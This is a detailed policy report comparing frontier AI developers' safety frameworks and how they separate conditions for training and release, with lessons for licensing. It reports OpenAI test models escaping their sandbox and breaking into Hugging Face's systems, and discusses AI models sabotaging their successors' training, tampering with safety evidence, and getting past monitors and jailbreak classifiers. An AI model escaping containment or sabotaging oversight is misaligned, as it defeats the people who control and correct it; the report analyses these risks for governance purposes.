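# Separate Conditions for Training and Deployment in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks, and What They Suggest for International Licences

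## Why would training and release need different conditions?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company describes the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and the precautions it will take when a model has them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and severe harms such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems.

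The companies set separate conditions for training a model and for using it. A development condition must be met before a company may train a model, or train it further. A deployment condition must be met before the model may be used by customers (external deployment) or by the company's own staff and systems (internal deployment). A government that wanted to license frontier models, alone or by treaty, would also have to decide which of these steps needs its permission. That depends on when a model becomes dangerous and who could do harm with it at each point.

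### From the first training run to release

A new model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. During pretraining, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. A run can take months on tens of thousands of chips. At intervals, engineers save a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the current weights. A checkpoint is already a working model that engineers can test, train further, or copy to another machine.

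Pretraining produces a system that is good at continuing text. Developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Many of the tasks, such as repairing a program, require the model to run commands on a computer, so developers keep it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that it should not be able to escape. Training also has no clear end. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

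Evaluators also test the model against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger precautions are required. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models, developers typically schedule these evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. A low score may only mean that the testing was inadequate, so evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do, sometimes by switching off some of its safeguards. The people and machines that run these tests therefore handle the model in its least restricted form, long before customers can use it.

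Once a model is useful, the developer's own staff start using it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This internal use can begin well before release, and some models are never released. External release may come in steps, with selected testers first and the general public later, and a company can separately decide to hold it back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. OpenAI similarly treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from the same month. Its protections are containment in sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse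 and misbehaviour at scale after release.

### Theft, harmful action and misuse

Severe harm can come about by three routes, and they open at different times.

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A thief can run it without the developer's filters and account checks and retrain it until it refuses nothing, and nobody can recall the stolen copy. This risk begins as soon as one checkpoint has a dangerous ability, whether or not the company ever means to sell the model. Security controls, which protect the weights from theft and the systems that hold them from intrusion, therefore have to be in place before training produces the ability. As an example of the work involved, Anthropic's policy page (2026) still carries plans published in October 2024 for temporary access to the weights only with a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval; strict separation between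 teams; and fake weights as bait for intruders. A company that waited for an alarming test result before starting this work would have the dangerous weights on its servers without adequate protection until it finished.

A model can also do damage on its own initiative. To do so it needs some freedom to act, which it first gets in reinforcement learning and in tests of its hacking skills. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got around their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Internal use gives a model more opportunity to do damage. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic is concerned about systems that AI developers use extensively in their own work, because such systems could tamper with the training of their successors and with the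 evidence about their own safety. The remedies are containment, monitoring, code review and tests of the model's inclinations, and developers need to apply them during training and internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI calls the standard aspirational for now.

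Misuse by customers is the last risk to arise, because outsiders can ask a model for help with a weapon only once the company gives them access. Developers guard against it by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, checking who holds an account, and having teams look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a refusal. These misuse safeguards do little before the model has users, and developers cannot test them properly before the model exists.

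The basic reason for placing security controls at the development stage and misuse safeguards at the release stage is that neither can replace the other. A filter on a product does not stop someone from stealing the model's weights, and securing the weights does not stop a customer from misusing the product with a clever prompt. OpenAI's framework broadly follows this logic. At its lower threshold, High, the company requires misuse safeguards before deployment and, in the wording METR quotes, "appropriate security controls as they are developed". At its upper threshold, Critical, it requires safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model.

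How much each route to harm matters depends on the ability in question. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders, and gave two reasons. First, it said the biological and chemical danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. Second, it said the danger from models that automate AI research came mostly from sabotage inside the company and had little to do with theft. The conclusion is open to doubt, since a stolen model can also reach large numbers of people if the thief publishes it. But the reasoning explains why a single list of precautions, applied at a single moment, is poorly suited to these different dangers.

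The risks of training and release overlap. Employees can misuse a model too, and Anthropic notes that internal tools are often less restricted than products. A released model that works as an agent for customers can still cause harm on its own. A developer that publishes its weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models, gives up both security against theft and safeguards against misuse, because anyone can download the model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. For such a developer, safety depends almost entirely on the release decision.

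Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so a single permission at that stage would have to be granted without that knowledge, although it would be simpler and would in principle cover everything that follows. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in 2024, it dropped a fixed safety margin between its current models and its thresholds, conceding that the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions of how wide the margin should be. A single permission before release would come too late. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, the date of *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. During those weeks the weights existed and OpenAI's staff were running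 the model, but a rule about release alone would have required nothing of the company.

### "If a model can do X, we will do Y"

METR introduced the idea behind the frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. The commitments are conditional. For example, Anthropic would apply stricter protections if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological or chemical weapon. This form is attractive because experts disagree about how fast AI will advance. People who expect an ability next year and people who never expect it can still agree on what to do if it appears. Developers also have to do little until a model comes close to having the ability.

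From early on, Anthropic's safety framework set separate standards for security and deployment. In its second version, of October 2024, reaching a threshold could call for a higher security standard, a higher deployment standard, or both. It proved harder to define when a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic began with tests fixed in advance, but the same revision replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold, on the ground that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger too early.

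### What companies promised in Seoul

The conditional form became an international promise in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. METR counted four more signatories by December 2025. The companies promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions, and to explain how they would stay below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no precaution could keep its risks under the thresholds.

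That last promise covers both training and release, but it doesn't specify which precautions each requires. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body can force a signatory to keep its promise. Of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, METR counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. The count doesn't measure how demanding the conditions were, and it predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

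### Policy and licence

A licence is a public authority's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as operating a nuclear power station. The authority sets the conditions, examines the applicant's evidence, inspects afterwards, and can refuse, suspend or withdraw the licence. An operator who goes ahead without one breaks the law. Under a voluntary policy, the company does nearly all of this itself. At Anthropic, which calls its policy voluntary, the chief executive and a designated officer judge each risk assessment, and the board approves changes to the policy. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals made no similar ones. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases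 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such competitor clauses make sense for a company that cannot bind its rivals. A licensing authority has less need of them because it can bind competing developers, at least within its own territory.

Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. It adds that countries should align their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. A licence could depend on a single judgment of this kind, or a staged licence could grant permission in separate steps, each with its own conditions and evidence.

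### The versions so far

The dates below come from Anthropic's changelog, the version list in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, and the two editions of OpenAI's policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Company | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
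| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Version 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | 3.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | 3.1 |
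| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | 3.4 |

OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but it describes this as a companion document for legal requirements in California and the European Union, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August 2026 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It still judged Astra by the 2025 edition on 1 September, and no successor was evident by early December. Google DeepMind's list ended with version 3.1 at the end of July 2026, the last date confirmed for that company. When Zinner (2026) checked Anthropic's policy page in November for *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the latest entry was a risk report from August, so version 3.4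 still stood. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy, and the other four were amendments, some of them minor.

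## How did Anthropic's policy decide when training had to stop, from 2023 to 2025?

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause training if a model came close to a dangerous ability before the company could protect the model's weights well enough. The company tested its models for such abilities as they grew. The rule went through four versions, numbered 1.0 to 2.2, before version 3.0 replaced it with published safety goals and risk reports.

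### Possessing a model and using it

Anthropic modelled version 1.0 loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's graded rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of precautions. ASL-1 was for systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Claude 2, which could give some weapons-related information, but too unreliably for it to be of practical use. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and higher levels.

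Every level from ASL-2 upwards had two lists of precautions. Containment measures addressed the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, such as theft by someone who wants a weapon, and Anthropic needed them to store the weights or continue training. Deployment measures addressed the risks of running the model, and Anthropic needed them before anyone used it. At ASL-3 the containment list was mostly about security. It required that non-state attackers be unlikely to steal the weights and that states be unable to do so cheaply. The deployment list required that leading experts fail to get dangerous help from the model after dozens of hours of trying on each subject.

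Anthropic's own use of a model counted as deployment, and the company would have to log and monitor an ASL-3 model's outputs even during reinforcement learning. The two lists did not divide neatly into one for training and one for release, because the later part of training required some measures from both.

A model counted as ASL-3 if it had the relevant ability at any stage of training, or could gain it through further work costing less than 1% of what the original training cost. Someone who stole the model could remove its safety training for less than that, so its refusals did not affect its level.

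In October 2024, version 2.0 renamed the two lists the Security Standard and the Deployment Standard. It used "ASL" only for precautions, whereas the term had previously described models too. Under version 1.0, a model that reached ASL-3 had to meet the requirements on both lists. Version 2.0 instead set separate requirements for each capability threshold.

### Tests, intervals and the sixfold margin

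Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test for the next level's warning signs after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computation needed to reach the same performance without any improvement in methods, so a better algorithm raises it even when the chips stay the same. Anthropic also had to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

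Anthropic listed five sample tasks to test whether a model could operate independently, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a simple worm that spreads between poorly protected computers. In another, it had to alter an openly available model so that it insulted anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic had no such list yet for biological weapons because it was still working out with outside experts what to test.

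Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. This sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests, so that training could continue while evaluators worked. If a test found nothing, the model would still be at most two-thirds of the way to the danger at the next test.

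If a test did give a warning, Anthropic had committed itself to a fixed response:

1. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, write better tests, amend the policy and resume.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, keep training paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
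4. If the model had already passed the level, lock down the weights at once and bring in the chief executive and the head of information security to decide whether to delete them.

These steps did not depend on deployment measures. A company without adequate misuse safeguards would have to delay its product, but it could continue training. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

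### A run ten times larger

If the last model Anthropic tested used 1 unit of effective compute and the company starts a run that will use 10, the first test is due at 4 units, 40% of the way through. The next would be due at 16 units, which the run never reaches. The finished model will have used only 2.5 times as much effective compute as the tested checkpoint, so it needs a new test only when the three-month limit expires.

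Suppose the danger begins at 8 units. With a sixfold margin, the warning level is about 1.3 units, so the old model, at 1 unit, did not reach it. The checkpoint at 4 units does, and training pauses halfway to the danger. Without a test during the run, Anthropic would have finished with a model at 10 units, past the danger point. If the danger begins at 30 units instead, the warning level is 5 units. The checkpoint at 4 units is below that, so training continues, and the finished model is only a third of the way to the danger.

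More efficient training methods change when tests are due. If a new algorithm makes each unit of computation as useful as two were before, the same 10-unit run reaches 20 units of effective compute and needs tests at 4 and 16, after 20% and 80% of the actual computation.

The scheme works only if the actual margin is at least as large as the interval between tests. Suppose the tests in fact give a warning at a third of the danger level, and danger begins at 3.5 units. The warning level is then about 1.2 units. The old model passes its test at 1 unit, but by the next test, at 4 units, the new model is already dangerous.

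### What Anthropic missed in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0 and disclosed four shortfalls. It had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. In one area, it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company had also replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment.

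Anthropic judged that none of this had put the safety of its models at more than minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, but the missing margin was a serious gap because the whole timetable of tests depended on it. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these failures, since no outsider could have found them, but its remedies were less reassuring. It addressed the weak techniques purely through better practice, by introducing systematic tracking. For the other three shortfalls, it changed the policy: it extended the time limit to six months, clarified the ambiguous passage and dropped the sixfold margin. Its reason for the longer interval was that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods. Still, Anthropic rewrote requirements it had itself missed, which a licence would not normally allow.

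Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, evaluators first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed, which meant a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. If it was, they had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. They had to map the likely threats, test versions of the model without safety training, and forecast how results might change before the next assessment. If they could not make the case for a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

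This was stricter than the old rule because uncertainty now counted against the company, but looser because evaluators had only informal forecasts of how far a run could safely continue. In the example above, the assessment would still fall due at 4 units. Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month. For a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could allow less than another fourfold increase before the next safeguards were in place.

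### When the safeguards were not ready

Version 2.0 also changed what happened when a model needed ASL-3 protection that Anthropic could not yet provide, and these rules stayed the same until 2026. The company could first use interim measures that were quicker to set up and gave equal assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network or sending questions on risky subjects to a weaker model. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if the problem was security. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

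Meanwhile the company would not train any model with abilities comparable to, or greater than, those of the model that needed ASL-3 security. It would compare the two during pretraining, and count the new model as comparable once it had used at least as much effective compute. Suppose later testing shows that the 1-unit model needs ASL-3 security. The new run must then stop at 1 unit, a tenth of the way through. It may resume once Anthropic has met the security standard and established that it is sufficient for the new model. Read literally, the policy allowed Anthropic to keep the old model under interim measures, but not to continue the new run under them. According to a footnote, Anthropic had to meet only the security standard, not the deployment standard, to resume training.

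### Which abilities required which standard

Version 2.0 had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for automated AI research and development (AI R&D). In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a higher CBRN threshold and split the AI R&D threshold in two.

| Threshold | Ability | Security standard | Other requirements |
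|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with a basic technical education to make or obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 deployment standard |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improving the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 deployment standard expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | A written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
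| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least ASL-4 | A written case expected |

The research thresholds did not require stronger deployment measures because the worry was a model pursuing its own goals inside the company, and filtering customers' requests does little about that. Instead, Anthropic would have to describe in writing the most pressing risks of this kind and how it had reduced them. The pause rule mentioned only security, so it was unclear whether training also had to wait for that document.

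Anthropic calculated the AI R&D-5 threshold from past rates of progress. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used for frontier training grew about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms multiplied this by 2.8, and that improvements after training multiplied it by another 3, for a total of about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in a single year, or 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Because this threshold describes the pace of the whole field, no test of a single checkpoint could show whether a model had reached it, so Anthropic relied on a simpler test. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company considered both research thresholds ruled out. Version 1.0 had treated roughly this level of ability as a trigger for ASL-3. Version 2.0 made it a signal for further testing,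 because Anthropic no longer thought that it justified ASL-3 protection.

Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's original promise to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. The company called the requirement needlessly complicated, because thresholds do not come in neat levels. It still promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached it, but by May 2025 it had named the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds without writing the ASL-4 standards.

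The exceptions also became broader. In 2023, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, and in consultation with governments. It also rejected the argument that rivals' dangerous models would make its own acceptable. By version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) justified this on the grounds that the company would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge that total risk and press the US government to regulate.

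### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), evaluators had tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including versions without safety training. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so the final report included all their scores. One internal team wrote the assessment, a second criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

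One test measured how much the model helped people. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). *Claude 4*, a primer on the models, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. That is a 2.53-fold improvement, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, produced a 1.70-fold improvement and stayed at ASL-2.

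The groups were small and the margins of error wide, so the true figure for Opus 4 could easily be above or below the limit. Expert testers found substantially more risk in parts of the process, but both models made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers, as The Stack reported in *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and applied it as a precaution.

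Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had decided to protect the next one more strongly even if testing had not yet shown the need. The report mentions no pause in training. The main new misuse safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because building a weapon takes long and repeated help. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, watched forums and black markets for them, and aimed to patch each one within days or weeks. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when evaluators repeated their biology questions, though testers had earlier found a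 few jailbreaks that might have worked.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An automated system now enforced the rule that a colleague must approve any access to the weights. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it called preliminary. Weights are very large files, so a strict enough limit would make copying them slow, and a thief would probably be noticed. Security work occupied 5.2% of Anthropic's staff, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the policy anticipated.

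### The change eight days earlier

On 14 May, version 2.2 of the policy had narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. Until then, the standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. The new version excluded anyone with standing access to systems that process model weights, and anyone who could request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor. It considered jailbreaks and sabotage more important than theft, and argued that relatively few employees would be able to steal a model.

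The day after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) disagreed in a post in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, arguing that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not protected against its own staff may not be well protected against organised crime either. On weapons, Greenblatt replied that thieves might steal a model for commercial reasons and that it could then spread widely. On AI research, a stolen model that could replace junior researchers might speed up the work of a careless or hostile rival. The ASL-3 standard also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, and Greenblatt considered that threshold very high.

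Anthropic's reasoning also fits poorly with its own table. At AI R&D-4, the table required both the written case about misaligned goals and the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the weights. Yet Anthropic justified the change by saying that the danger at that threshold generally did not depend on theft. If so, it is unclear why the threshold required the security standard at all, and if theft does matter, Anthropic had little reason to weaken the standard.

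Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have been in breach before 14 May. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. The immediate danger did not seem great to Greenblatt, nor did other companies' policies seem better, but the main complaint was that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's own account.

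In the same thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt partly defended late changes. He argued that a company that does not yet understand a risk may learn more as the decision approaches, and may reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. On this view, a voluntary policy is useful mainly because it shows how a company is thinking, and the public should not treat it as a binding commitment. Greenblatt answered that publishing a policy early gives people time to criticise it, and that they lose this time if the company weakens the policy just as it comes into use. Cotton-Barratt was sympathetic and suggested a public comment period before changes take effect. Anthropic's policy required the company to publish each change before it took effect, but set no minimum notice period.

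## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause, and what governs training now?

On 24 February 2026, nine months after it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped the pause rule and rewrote most of the policy that contained it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with public safety goals, regular risk reports, and an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do.

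Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, no model capability is enough by itself to stop training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to continue, and Anthropic publishes the reasoning every few months. It promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what other developers are doing.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the company would apply the safeguards itself and use its test results to persuade rivals and governments to act too. But the results were unclear. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, although a pass does not show that a model could really help someone build a weapon. A long trial that Anthropic supported in a working laboratory also gave ambiguous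 results, and such studies take so long that a stronger model is available before they end.

Anthropic also had trouble judging its models' ability to do AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

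Anthropic was also disappointed by politics. Some governments, including California, New York and the European Union, had begun to require safety frameworks, but the company saw little interest in safety at the US federal level, where competitiveness and growth had taken priority.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the higher safety levels alone. ASL-3 had proved manageable, but to show what later levels might require, Anthropic pointed to the security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. The top level, SL5, is meant to stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards that were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the point of the policy.

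SL5 is an extreme example, however. The new policy recommends roughly SL4 security, one level lower, for novel weapons and automated research, although Anthropic adds that the right level for novel weapons depends on the strongest attackers not bound by any agreement. The difficulty of SL5 does not show that SL4 was out of reach, and the announcement does not estimate how much SL4 would cost or how long it would take.

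The old rule was also not about to stop training at AI R&D-4, the threshold that Opus 4.6 had approached. That threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had in place since May 2025, and a written case about misaligned goals, which the sabotage report already came close to providing. The thresholds that could have halted training were CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, and Anthropic had never written the ASL-4 standards for them. The company said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached those thresholds.

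### The argument about rivals

In the policy, Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective-action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger comes from all developers together. If one pauses to install safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

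This conclusion does not follow just from the fact that others carry on. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe and a careless rival adds 4. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from 5 to 4. The pause raises the total only if it increases the rival's risk by more than 1 point. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to the rival, or if nobody produced the safety methods that the rival would have copied.

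Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that this kind of influence is strong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few recruits had done so, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks the effect is greatest for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, which adds to the risk. Anecdotes about recruitment cannot settle which effect is larger. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stands still while careless ones advance, has not yet arisen.

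If the problem is collective, it needs a collective remedy, and Anthropic has asked for one. In June 2026 it suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mechanism would be loosely modelled on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

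### One plan for Anthropic, another for the industry

The new policy separates what Anthropic intends to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Its central table has three columns: a threshold, the company's own plan and the recommendation for the industry. In shortened form, with a name for each threshold, it looks like this in version 3.4:

| Threshold | What the model can do, or how people use it | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
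|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replaces the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend such protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
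| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Has enough access, autonomy and cunning for damaging sabotage to be plausible | Report on abilities, inclinations, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical AI development, alignment tests, better searches for jailbreaks, externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments about state-backed users and thieves, malicious insiders, and the goals of the models themselves |

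Anthropic asks for arguments here because it found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It now uses the term ASL only for protections that already exist.

The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A company can cross it without further training by giving an existing model more responsibility and more access to sensitive systems. No test during training would catch that, which is a good reason for a separate condition on internal use.

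Anthropic's plan for itself falls furthest short of its recommendations where the danger is greatest. For known weapons, it expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it does not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For automated research, it recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This is far stricter than the security standard of May 2025, which did not cover threats from many of the company's own staff. Yet its own plan at this threshold is a list of projects, and Anthropic says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

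The recommendation on automated research also matters for treaties. Developers inside a credible safety regime would not need to guard against one another stealing their model weights. They could focus their security on attackers outside the regime, which would make the agreement's security requirements easier to meet.

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining automated research. Version 3.0, like the old AI R&D-5 threshold, described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later explained that this could mean either that AI as a whole advanced twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In version 3.1, it chose the first meaning.

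In version 3.4, Anthropic added that a steady or slowing overall pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend gives grounds to expect the trend to continue. Under this definition, a model could do much of a company's research and still stay below the threshold if another input, such as chips, became scarcer. It would then cross the threshold only if it could also replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on this threshold, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

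### Goals and reports in place of standards

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its plans for security, alignment, misuse safeguards and policy. The goals Anthropic announced include having its own testers find more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme do, and using AI to search records of its development work for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic called these public goals rather than hard commitments, and promised to grade its progress openly.

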